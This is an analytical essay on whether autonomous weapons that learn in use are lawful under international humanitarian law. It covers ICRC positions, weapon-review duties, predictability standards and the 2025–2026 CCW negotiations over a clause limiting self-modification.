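A defence ministry that approves its own plan for a weapon's learning must still obey international law, which the ICRC argues may already forbid such weapons. Before 2021 the organisation had urged states to limit autonomous weapons without saying whether the limits should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practices. The ICRC (2021) then called for new binding rules in a formal position dated 12 May and explained its legal reasoning in a background paper. Its 2025 paper on autonomous weapons and IHL develops this reasoning in more detail.

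### The steps of the argument

The ICRC starts from the rule that prohibits weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". This is a rule of customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states and binds them without a treaty. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. The German V-2 rocket is a common example of a weapon that fails the first test, because its crews could aim it at a city but not at a particular factory. The effects of a biological weapon are hard to limit because infections spread.

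An autonomous weapon strikes when something matches its target profile, so its users need to know what will match. According to the ICRC's 2021 paper, users who cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot control and limit the weapon's effects, or explain afterwards why it hit a particular person or object.

The ICRC argues that users can lose this knowledge when a weapon's functioning is opaque. It may be opaque because it relies on machine learning, or because the way the weapon applies force changes during use, as when machine learning alters targeting parameters over time. In either case, the ICRC argues, neither the lawyer who reviews the weapon nor the officer who uses it could reasonably determine whether it was lawful. The ICRC's 2025 paper compares using such a weapon to "blind firing" and concludes that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature.

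The claim that users lose this knowledge is the easiest part to challenge, because it is partly about engineering. The munition with the adjustable threshold changes its targeting parameters in use when it moves the threshold between the tested limits of 0.80 and 0.90, but its users can still work out beforehand how many false alarms to expect at worst. The ICRC's wording allows for such a case, since the ICRC says only that opaque functioning "may prevent" people from understanding or predicting what a weapon will do.

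When the learning happens also matters. The ICRC holds that every attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so people must make all their legal assessments before then. A munition that learns between flights has finished changing before the next attack begins, and an officer could in principle have it tested first. If it learns in flight, it changes after the officer's last chance to assess it. The 2025 paper expresses particular concern about functioning that changes "after the commencement of an attack". The 2021 example of parameters that change over time seems to cover learning between flights as well.

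### "Potentially", "likely" and the request for new law

The ICRC states its conclusion with varying confidence, even within the 2025 paper. In the executive summary, it says that opaque functioning, for example where learning changes a weapon after activation, "potentially" makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. In the main text, it says without qualification that a weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It then discusses swarms, which are groups of weapons that may behave together in ways that none would alone. It concludes that "such machine learning-based" weapons would "likely" be indiscriminate. Because this conclusion follows the discussion of swarms, it is unclear whether it applies to every weapon that learns in use.

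The argument best supports the word "potentially", because the answer depends on the particular weapon and its intended use. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends judging whether a system is reliable for a given task and a given user, and says that few blanket conclusions about particular weapons are likely to hold under that approach. The customary rule also depends on a weapon's normal or expected circumstances of use. In 2025 the ICRC wrote that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in "all" of these circumstances. That standard is demanding for a munition intended for both the open sea and cities, and would be easier to meet if its makers restricted it to the sea.

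The ICRC also argues that a weapon that is lawful in general can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. Two of its examples closely fit the munition that searches for troop carriers along ten kilometres of road. An officer would be making an indiscriminate attack by activating the munition where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it.

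The example about ignorance is the stronger objection to learning in use. If the recogniser has changed freely since its last test, the officer does not know whether buses now trigger it, even if they don't. The example about expected civilian triggers applies equally to a fixed model with a known tendency to mistake buses for carriers.

The ICRC argues that an express ban would be useful even if the law already prohibits such weapons, because states disagree about what existing law requires and a ban would clarify which weapons count as indiscriminate. It also wants a treaty to do more than clarify the law. It says that existing IHL "does not hold all the answers", and points out that states have made treaties against weapons whose use the general rules did not absolutely prohibit. It considers bans made before armies fielded the weapon, such as the one on blinding lasers, to be among the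 most successful.

The proposed ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Requiring an explanation probably goes beyond the customary rule, although the ICRC treats it as part of existing law. Users have to predict what a weapon will hit in order to direct it and limit its effects, but they can often predict this without knowing how its software reaches a decision. A weapon that was thoroughly tested but hard to explain might therefore be lawful today but unlawful under the proposed treaty. In 2021 the ICRC connected explanation with holding people accountable for violations, a subject its 2025 paper does not cover.

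This mixture of existing and proposed law has drawn criticism. The Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* says that once in the UN debate, the ICRC's advocacy of arms controls appeared to overshadow its role as guardian of the law of armed conflict. The criticism is partly fair where the ICRC treats explanation as an existing duty, but less so for the 2025 paper as a whole, which clearly labels most of its treaty proposals as recommendations.

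### When a changed weapon needs a new review

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The text, reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook, applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. It does not specify what a state must do if the weapon changes after adoption.

The gap matters because commanders rely on the legal review. William Boothby, a retired legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues to them comply with the law, within any limits the review sets. If a weapon has changed since its review, a commander may be relying on a legal opinion about an earlier version.

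Netta Goussac of SIPRI and the law professor Rain Liivoja describe a related difficulty in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). A reviewer needs to understand a capability fully and foresee its effects in normal use, but AI systems need repeated changes to stay safe and useful. Armed forces therefore acquire some of these systems more like a service than a product, which makes a single review before purchase a poor fit.

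States and lawyers broadly agree that some modifications require another legal review, but they differ over which ones. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe an example from a May 2025 symposium that shows how much these differences matter. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons stop recognising them as military objectives. A software update could solve the problem, but it might have to arrive within hours.

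Suppose instead that a munition adapts by itself and learns to identify a large vehicle covered in tyres as a tank. The table applies three existing tests to that change. A Belgian officer set out the second test, according to the ICRC's law and policy blog.

| Who uses the test | What requires a new review | Learning to recognise tanks covered in tyres |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | A change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets | Review required |
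| Belgian armed forces | A modification that alters the weapon's function | Unclear, since it still hunts tanks but recognises them differently |
| US Army | A modification that substantially changes the intended use or anticipated effects | Required if the munition may now attack other things, such as lorries carrying tyres |

The American test, like the one that SIPRI reported in 2021, works for updates that people install but not for changes that nobody has noticed. McKee and Colclough also describe the Army's rule as applying when soldiers modify a fielded system, which is hard to apply to a weapon that modifies itself. The ICRC's test is easier to use because any change to target selection is enough to require a review, but a munition that learned after every flight would need a review before every flight.

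Some lawyers propose periodic reviews after fielding. To remain preventive, each review would have to cover every version the weapon could reach before the next review. Suppose the munition's threshold starts at 0.90 and can fall by at most 0.005 per flight. If lawyers review it every ten flights, the first review must cover thresholds down to 0.90 − 10 × 0.005 = 0.85. After twenty flights, the threshold could reach its permanent limit of 0.80. The reviewers could just as well have approved the whole range from 0.80 to 0.90 at the start, if even the worst setting was lawful in the conditions they approved.

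Reviewing the permitted range of settings would also be practical for a large fleet. If 500 munitions learn separately, they may soon have 500 different settings, and no legal office could review each one in the middle of a war. One legal opinion on the range would cover them all, but only if reviewers can determine how every version within it behaves. They can do that for a single threshold, but not for the millions of parameters in an image recogniser.

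McKee and Colclough suggest something similar for updates made by people. Headquarters could do an overarching review of a base system, and legal staff in the theatre of war could review modifications to it. They also suggest letting individual units' legal advisers do preliminary reviews, and they want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly. These changes would speed up reviews but would not make a changed recogniser easier to understand. A unit's lawyer with a few hours for a review would still depend on whatever tests the engineers had managed to run.

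A weapon may need a new review even if it stays the same. Boothby notes that reviewers consider only the intended circumstances of use, so a change in those circumstances requires further legal advice. If a munition has learned over farmland and its unit then moves to a port, its users have two reasons to seek that advice, because both the weapon and the circumstances of its use have changed.

### How much foresight the law requires

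The ICRC's argument depends on how well users must be able to predict a weapon's effects. At the CCW expert group's meeting in September 2026, Singapore said that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Singapore's delegate added that lawyers assess a weapon's effects from its normal, intended or expected use.

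Singapore is right about the standard. Proportionality, for example, depends on what attackers expect beforehand, so an attack can be lawful even if it causes more harm than anyone could reasonably have foreseen. The ICRC also accepts imperfect prediction, asking that users be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". The ICRC and its critics disagree about what counts as reasonable, and whether a weapon that learns can meet that standard.

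Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, emphasises in an article for the Lieber Institute that combatants have always worked with incomplete and sometimes faulty information. The law requires them to make reasonable assessments in good faith but does not hold them strictly liable for every civilian death. On this view, a commander may use a weapon whose next action is uncertain. But Trumbull also says that combatants must use the information they have "or reasonably should have". An officer who knows that a munition has been learning for a month should presumably find out what it has learned. If nobody can find out, the officer's good faith does little to make launching it reasonable.

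The ICRC is sceptical of weapons whose performance users can describe only in probabilities. It raises this concern about swarms, but as a general objection it would also apply to artillery, because gunners have long described the accuracy of their shells in probabilities. In a standard model, if half the shells land within c metres of the aim point, the chance that a shell lands more than r metres from it is 2^(−(r/c)²). If c is 50, about one shell in 65,000 lands more than 200 metres away, so a gunner can judge the danger to a village without being able to predict where the next shell will fall.

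If a shell could adjust its own steering, and engineers had shown that c would always stay between 50 and 100 metres, the chance of landing more than 200 metres from the aim point would be at most 2^(−4), or one in 16. The gunner would have to plan for that figure, and would probably refuse some shots that would be acceptable with ordinary shells. The gunner would be firing blind only if nobody knew an upper limit for c. The comparison suits steering better than target recognition, because stray shells scatter around a known point, while a recogniser's mistakes occur wherever there is a misleading vehicle.

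In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object that the ICRC's proposed ban would be difficult to apply because predictability is a matter of degree. They add that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do, however unpredictable its choices are, so a munition with one small warhead cannot destroy a town. They would assess predictability together with other risks, and think a highly unpredictable weapon with a negligible impact might be acceptable under certain conditions.

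Lawyers often have to draw lines on a continuous scale, as when they decide whether civilian harm is "excessive", so the objection does not make a ban unworkable. But it does show that what the ICRC's proposal would ban depends mostly on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Without agreed tests or examples, two states could accept the same ban and reach opposite conclusions about the same munition.

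### Unpredictable soldiers and deliberate harm

Some critics doubt that predictability deserves so much attention. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, her remarks to an international Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) argued that "focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". She said that what counts as predictable enough probably depends on the decision-maker and the military objective. She added that people had arguably planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current conflicts in meticulous detail, using systems that worked exactly as instructed.

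Conroy's point is a good reason not to judge whether an attack is right by how predictable the weapon is. A perfectly predictable munition can be used to carry out an unlawful order. But unpredictability can still do harm, because a commander who wants to spare civilians needs to know what the weapon will hit. Predictability also makes deliberate wrongdoing easier to prove, because an officer who knew what the munition would do cannot blame an unexpected change in its software.

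Another criticism is that soldiers are unpredictable too. In a 2023 article, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Real soldiers have biases, get frightened and tire, especially in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with IHL better than human soldiers ever have. Soldiers also keep learning after training, and they do not undergo a legal review when combat changes their habits.

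In 2021, the ICRC had already rejected the comparison between people and machines, because people are responsible for the attack in either case. It would instead compare the results of using ordinary weapons against targets people choose with the results of using autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. This comparison is fairer, but the ICRC's further claim that autonomous weapons always make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack is too sweeping. A munition that attacks only a particular radar signal might well have more foreseeable effects than an artillery barrage on a wooded hill where soldiers suspect there is a radar.

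Boothby's reply to the point about soldiers is more relevant to learning in use. He suggests that people can identify, understand and learn from a soldier's mistake, but with AI they may not find out in time, or at all, what went wrong. Soldiers are also legally responsible for their actions. If a soldier fires on a bus, an officer can question him and change his orders, and a court can punish him. If a munition fires on a bus after weeks of learning and destroys its own parameters in the explosion, investigators may be unable to tell whether the rest of the fleet has the same fault. Flight records and saved versions of the parameters would partly address this objection, though investigators would still find it hard to explain the attack from the parameters alone.

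Boothby also doubts whether good test results are enough. A system may reach the right answers in testing through faulty logic, then apply the same logic later with disastrous results. Fixed models have this problem too, but learning in use makes it worse because the system may also develop new faulty logic after testing.

### Whether limits on learning give control over effects

In September 2026, Singapore also objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It said this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible for an air defence system with seconds to stop an incoming threat.

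According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC considers this part of existing law because users must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. On this view, a ship's crew could let its gun fire by itself if they had good grounds, when activating it, to expect only lawful effects. Israel's delegate listed system design, operational parameters and mission planning among the ways people can exercise judgement without supervising a weapon continuously. Tested limits on what a weapon may learn would be another such design measure.

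A weapon that keeps learning in use can meet this standard if its effects stay within limits that the officer knows before activating it. A munition that learns only how to steer could qualify if engineers had established the farthest it might land from its target. The officer would include that distance in the weapon's danger area and make sure the area contained no houses.

The munition with the adjustable threshold also lets its user foresee how it will behave, but this does not make every attack lawful. If the officer can expect up to four false alarms among 200 civilian vehicles, activating the munition on a busy road would probably be an indiscriminate attack, going by the ICRC's own example. On a road closed to civilians, the same limits might be adequate. The ICRC would in any case restrict all autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

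A munition whose recogniser can change does not meet the standard on a road with civilians, because engineers cannot reliably limit which vehicles it will come to treat as targets. Adding a run-time monitor would not be enough, because the ICRC says that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The officer would still need good grounds to believe that the monitor could catch the relevant mistakes.

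A short flight and a single warhead could limit the harm to civilians over an empty stretch of sea, even if the weapon's target recogniser changed freely. Whether the ICRC's proposed ban would cover this use depends on its wording. The 2021 recommendation concerns weapons whose "effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The 2025 paper sometimes uses the same wording, but its closing recommendations refer to a weapon's "functioning and effects". A rule about effects alone could allow the flight over the sea and some bounded learning elsewhere. If users also had to predict and explain how the weapon functioned, the rule would prohibit the flight and might prohibit much bounded learning too.

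The ICRC argues that the duty of precautions may require an attacker to replace even a lawful weapon with a different one, if that is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians. Suppose a unit has a fixed munition that it expects to produce one false alarm and a learning one that might produce four. If both can achieve the aim of the attack, the officer should choose the fixed one. But the fixed munition might miss its targets in mist or when tanks are covered in tyres, which could give the officer a better reason to use the learning one.

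## State proposals on self-modifying weapons, 2018 to November 2026

The ICRC's proposed ban would apply to learning weapons only because their effects are hard to predict. Some governments and advisers have tried to write rules about learning itself. China and a French ethics committee included learning in their definitions of the weapons they reject. The CCW expert group instead drafted a clause on what a weapon may change about itself, and states were still arguing over the wording in September 2026, in the last week of the group's mandate.

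### Definitions from China and France

In April 2018, China gave the expert group a position paper that listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The first four are that the weapon is lethal, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, and kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets. The fifth, which China called "evolution", is that the weapon learns on its own by interacting with its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expect. In a 2022 working paper, China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described "acceptable" ones as weapons that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

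China's idea of evolution allows bounded learning. A munition that adjusts its attack threshold only between 0.80 and 0.90, or its steering only within tested limits, never does anything its engineers did not expect. A munition whose recogniser could come to accept any vehicle would probably count as evolving. But the test depends on what people expected, so an army could weaken it by setting very loose expectations for its weapons. Reviewers would also struggle to apply the test before the weapon had learned anything.

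China seems to require all five characteristics at once, which is a bigger problem. A munition whose recogniser changes freely would fall outside the category if it had a working off switch. Armies have little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target, so a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would prohibit almost nothing that anyone wants to build. The 2022 paper also leaves a gap between its two categories, acceptable and unacceptable weapons. A munition seems to fit neither category if it flies out of radio contact, where nobody can suspend it, but attacks only vehicles that match its profile.

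The French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021. It defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use, and can decide on actions without military command assessing the situation. The committee rejected such weapons. It accepted partially autonomous ones on conditions that include commanders assessing the situation and setting limits on time and area.

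A "framework of use" is easier to work with than "expectations" because somebody has to define the framework in advance. Learning that stays inside it is close to what the field calls bounded learning, so the French definition would allow both the munition with the adjustable threshold and the one that learns to steer, and might even allow some learning in target recognition. But the definition does not specify how narrow the framework must be or how thoroughly engineers must test what it permits. For example, a framework under which a munition "may adapt its recognition of enemy vehicles" would cover almost any change to its recogniser.

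The French definition can also be criticized for covering almost no weapons, since a weapon has to meet both parts of it. If an officer studies the road before launching a munition, command has assessed the situation, so the munition is not fully autonomous under this definition, however much it changes afterwards. The committee's conditions for partially autonomous weapons partly answer this objection, because a munition outside the definition might still fail to meet them. Such narrow definitions make agreement easier mainly because no state has to give up a weapon it has or wants.

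### The CCW clause, December 2025 to July 2026

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The definition does not mention learning, so it covers both weapons with fixed models and weapons that learn.

The draft addresses learning in a list of measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. One measure is to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters "without human intervention", and the draft names real-time machine learning as one way this could happen. Several states had endorsed a similar rule by 2021, against weapons overriding a commander's limits. The draft's version is weaker because "significantly" implies that a weapon may make insignificant changes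 to its mission parameters on its own.

Two other provisions in the draft could affect learning weapons. One prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Under the other, states should review any modification that significantly changes a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets.

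The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, discussed the draft in January 2026 with observers, who include campaign groups and states outside the treaty. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some objected to the language on machine learning, particularly the word "significantly". A few pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each modification. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems altogether.

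The formal session in March focused more on whether the text should mention human control at all. According to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered that too weak. The dispute mattered for the clause on learning because the draft presented it as one way to exercise human control. Without a duty to exercise control, states would have less reason to treat the clause as more than a suggestion.

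UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft from 5 June and a draft final report from 7 July. Judging by how delegates quoted it, the July clause covered "target" parameters as well as mission parameters and replaced "significantly" with "substantially". It required a human to execute or authorise any substantial change, which is clearer than "human intervention", a phrase that could have meant almost any human involvement. But the clause applied only while the weapon was "active in an operational context", so it arguably didn't cover a munition that changed its parameters in a hangar between flights.

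In August the ICRC urged states to keep the July text as a minimum. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the clause among the measures whose level of detail "must not be lost". The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Neither addition mentions learning. The limit on targets would make it less likely that a target had become civilian by the time of the strike, but it would not stop a recogniser altered by learning from mistaking an ordinary bus for a tank.

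### The argument over the clause in September

Before the final session, the Chair proposed deleting the words "while active in an operational context". He said on 1 September that changes a weapon initiates and approves itself are a problem whether or not it is operating, according to the United Nations transcript, which was produced by speech recognition and is not an official record. The deletion, which Germany and Denmark supported, would extend the clause to learning between flights.

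Türkiye wanted the words restored. Its delegate argued that a weapon facing jamming or a cyberattack needs some autonomy to defend itself, navigate safely and complete its mission. As an alternative, Türkiye suggested that a human could authorise either the modification or "the subsequent use of the modified system". This would suit a munition that learns between flights, because an officer could inspect the new version before deciding whether to launch it. But unless the officer also had to know what had changed, an ordinary launch order would satisfy the rule, since launching the munition authorises its use.

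Other delegations disagreed about who should authorise changes and how much freedom the weapon should have. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting, Belgium worried that a weapon might propose a change to someone working for its manufacturer, who would then approve it. Belgium wanted the text to specify approval by a human operating the system. An operator would know the mission, but the manufacturer's engineer might be better able to judge how the change would affect the recogniser, so a sensible procedure would probably need both people.

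Israel objected to requiring human authorisation for each change, since lawful updates might occur within "predefined legal and technical constraints". This is the clearest defence of bounded learning in the September debate. But Israel's proposed wording was much looser than its argument, because it would have prohibited only modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL" and would not have required anyone to define or test the constraints. A state might therefore not discover that a change was unacceptable until the weapon had made it.

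China also had concerns about the clause, although its own papers list evolution among the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Its delegate said that the clause might lead to constant human control and that it ruled out reliable authorisation by humans. The two positions are compatible because China's definition covers only learning that exceeds human expectations, which shows how little the definition commits China to. The United States called the clause problematic "from both a practical and legal perspective", and had said that morning that it was hard to see how such a measure would always be necessary to implement the rules on attacks.

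Italy, by contrast, supported the clause because it would limit AI systems that "self-learn after activation" and might change the parameters humans had entered. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, describes the clause as an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. That description overstates the clause, which would still have let the weapon make changes that were not substantial by itself.

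India asked what separates a substantial modification from a non-substantial one. No delegation seems to have offered a threshold, but New Zealand proposed "materially" instead, to cover small changes that still have a material effect. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair adopted "material" throughout the text on 3 September because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. Britain had said that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with the standard of materiality.

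The new word is an improvement if people read it as New Zealand did. A tiny adjustment to a recogniser's parameters may be insubstantial by ordinary measures and still add buses to the munition's targets. A test based on effects would flag that adjustment but would not flag a much larger one that did not change what the munition did.

But the Chair did not say what a changed weapon should be compared with. Suppose a munition mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for targets, and what it learns on each flight multiplies that rate by 1.05. After one flight the rate is 2.1%, which few people would call a material change. After fifty flights it is 2% × 1.05⁵⁰, or about 23%. If reviewers compare each version with the one before, they may never see a material change. They would have to compare each version with the last one that a human approved.

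### Türkiye's reading and what the clause leaves open

The Chair stopped the clock on Friday 4 September, and the group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday. A few hours earlier, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate had put on record its interpretation that the clause, by then renumbered 36(d), still lets a weapon act autonomously within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", for example in self-protection and navigation. The clause therefore seems to be in the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

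Türkiye's reading is partly reasonable. A rule against changing the mission parameters still allows a weapon to act within them, as a munition that learns to steer around bad weather would. "Self-protection" is harder to accept without qualification, because it could mean dodging a missile or attacking whoever launched it. No other delegation asked to respond, but this is weak evidence that the others agreed, since it was the end of a long week.

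The largest gap in the clause is also clear on this reading, since a munition can keep every parameter its commander set and still change how it recognises targets. Whether the clause covers such a change depends on whether "target parameters" means only what the commander selects, such as "troop carriers", or also the target profile inside the machine. The table shows how each meaning would apply to four changes that a munition might make without human approval.

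| Change | Only the officer's settings count | The target profile counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Extends its search area by two kilometres | Covered | Covered |
| Adjusts its steering within tested limits | Not covered | Not covered |
| Lowers its attack threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 | Not covered | Probably covered, since expected false alarms quadruple |
| Begins to accept lorries as troop carriers | Not covered | Covered |

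The narrow meaning of the clause does not cover most of what makes learning in use dangerous. The broad meaning would protect civilians much better, but it could also apply to the munition with the adjustable threshold, which uses one of the safer forms of learning in target recognition, unless a human can authorise a whole range of changes in advance. The phrase "authorised by a human" does not obviously rule out such advance approval. An officer who approves every threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 has authorised each one, provided that engineers have told the officer what the worst setting would do. China evidently feared that others would read the clause more strictly.

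The provision on reviewing modifications partly fills the gap, because it refers directly to the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Pakistan told the meeting that this provision matters more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind of weapon. Russia wanted to delete it, arguing that a legal review already covers the point. Like other rules on reviewing modifications, the provision depends on somebody noticing the change, and the December wording does not require a weapon to report one.

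States also disagreed about limits that could have contained the damage from a bad change. The December draft mentioned the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. The Chair's August suggestions removed this because a limit on the "scale" of an operation was considered enough. Norway wanted it back, arguing that requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. Such a cap would be particularly valuable for a reusable drone that learns, since it limits how many mistakes a changed recogniser can make before a person looks at the results. Czechia replied that a weapon facing many incoming threats may need to fire many times quickly. This is a good argument against a low cap for air defence, but not against some cap for a drone that hunts vehicles.

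Egypt, Ireland and the ICRC wanted to make these measures mandatory, while the United States, South Korea and Czechia regarded them largely as examples from which states could choose according to the circumstances. The United States considered only three measures always necessary, none of which limited self-modification: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm.

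### The paragraph on the four qualities

A separate paragraph could have covered changes in target recognition more directly. The December draft did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. According to Acheson, some observers asked the Chair in January to restore earlier language on the first three. The July draft included all four. The ICRC describes that draft as requiring a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". A munition whose target recogniser changed freely would have had difficulty meeting that standard, even if the munition never changed its mission parameters.

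Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the paragraph on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that people cannot judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful unless they can anticipate how the weapon will behave (predictability), and that their judgement means little unless the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, it said, nobody can investigate properly or hold individuals accountable without traceability and explainability. Its delegate called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

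Russia objected that it was unclear what the terms meant and how they would be applied. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. The objection about meaning has some substance. UNIDIR and the ICRC define predictability differently, and Britain showed that day that "traceable" also has more than one meaning. Many people use it to mean that a strike can be traced back to a responsible person. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, Britain's delegate explained that as a technical term it generally means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, data and decision logic. Britain suggested referring only to explainability.

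For a weapon that learns, however, "traceable" and "explainable" are different requirements. A traceable munition would save each version of its parameters and a record of the data that changed them, so that investigators could rerun a decision. An explainable munition would provide a reason for its strike that people could understand. Engineers can make a munition traceable by storing enough data, even if nobody ever manages to make one explainable, so dropping "traceable" would have removed the more practical requirement.

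The other difficulty was how much of each quality to demand. Australia and Singapore wanted the weapon to be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Australia would have set the level at what people need to judge whether the weapon's functioning and effects comply with IHL. But the Chair had just removed "adequate" because delegations found it ambiguous. States could disagree about what was enough if the qualifier stayed, but removing it meant a strict reader could demand more predictability than any weapon achieves in combat. Australia's link to human judgement was the better solution, and it would have allowed a weapon with tested bounds on its learning to qualify.

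Ukraine, which is fighting a war with AI-equipped drones, defended the paragraph. Its delegate said that any responsible user of such a weapon must want it to be reliable and predictable, and called the wording "ordinary common sense". Mexico and Peru also defended it. On 3 September the Chair proposed another version, which added an explanation of what the terms meant and required.

The attempt failed, and the final text mentions none of the four qualities, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames some states, including Russia and the United States, for demanding changes to wording that had broad support. The final text also drops ethical considerations and references to design and development, and it refers only to IHL rather than to international law as a whole.

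Some of the substance remains. When the Chair presented the report the following week, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The December draft had said that states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. The Chair changed this because understanding is difficult to ensure. The newer wording is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A munition's effects "can be understood" if an engineer at the factory could in principle work out what it had learned, even if the officer launching it knows nothing about the change.

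The rule on anticipating and limiting effects probably also survived in some form. It was paragraph 32 of the July draft, and Türkiye's final statement lists paragraph 32 among those that use the word "must". The United States had opposed the rule as an unclear duplicate of the general duty to obey the rules on attacks. If it survived, it restricts learning weapons more than the clause on mission parameters does, because it applies to a munition that attacks the wrong vehicles for any reason. But it covers a weapon's effects and not how it functions, so it would allow a munition whose functioning changes freely to be used over an empty sea.

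### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group sent its report to the treaty's Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November. The group recommended that states consider and endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how its work should continue.

Support for treaty negotiations had grown quickly. More than 40 states favoured them at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end, according to Varella. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. Those 70 were about 55% of the 128 parties, enough to win a vote, but a consensus rule lets a single state block a decision.

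At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would not settle what the group had left unresolved. It complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The ICRC also wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, with talks in 2027. Russia wanted a new expert group that would "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and thought states should decide for themselves how to exercise control. Britain wanted a mandate that built on the report and could attract broad support, while China wanted one acceptable to all. Türkiye had already said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

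The conference did not produce the mandate for treaty talks that Austria and the ICRC wanted, because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST.

For weapons that learn in use, the group did not settle at its September session what counts as a "material" change or whether target parameters include the target profile. It also dropped the four qualities. As long as the CCW works by consensus, any state that resisted those terms can block them again. The group put forward its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so the same states could also try to remove the clause on mission parameters.
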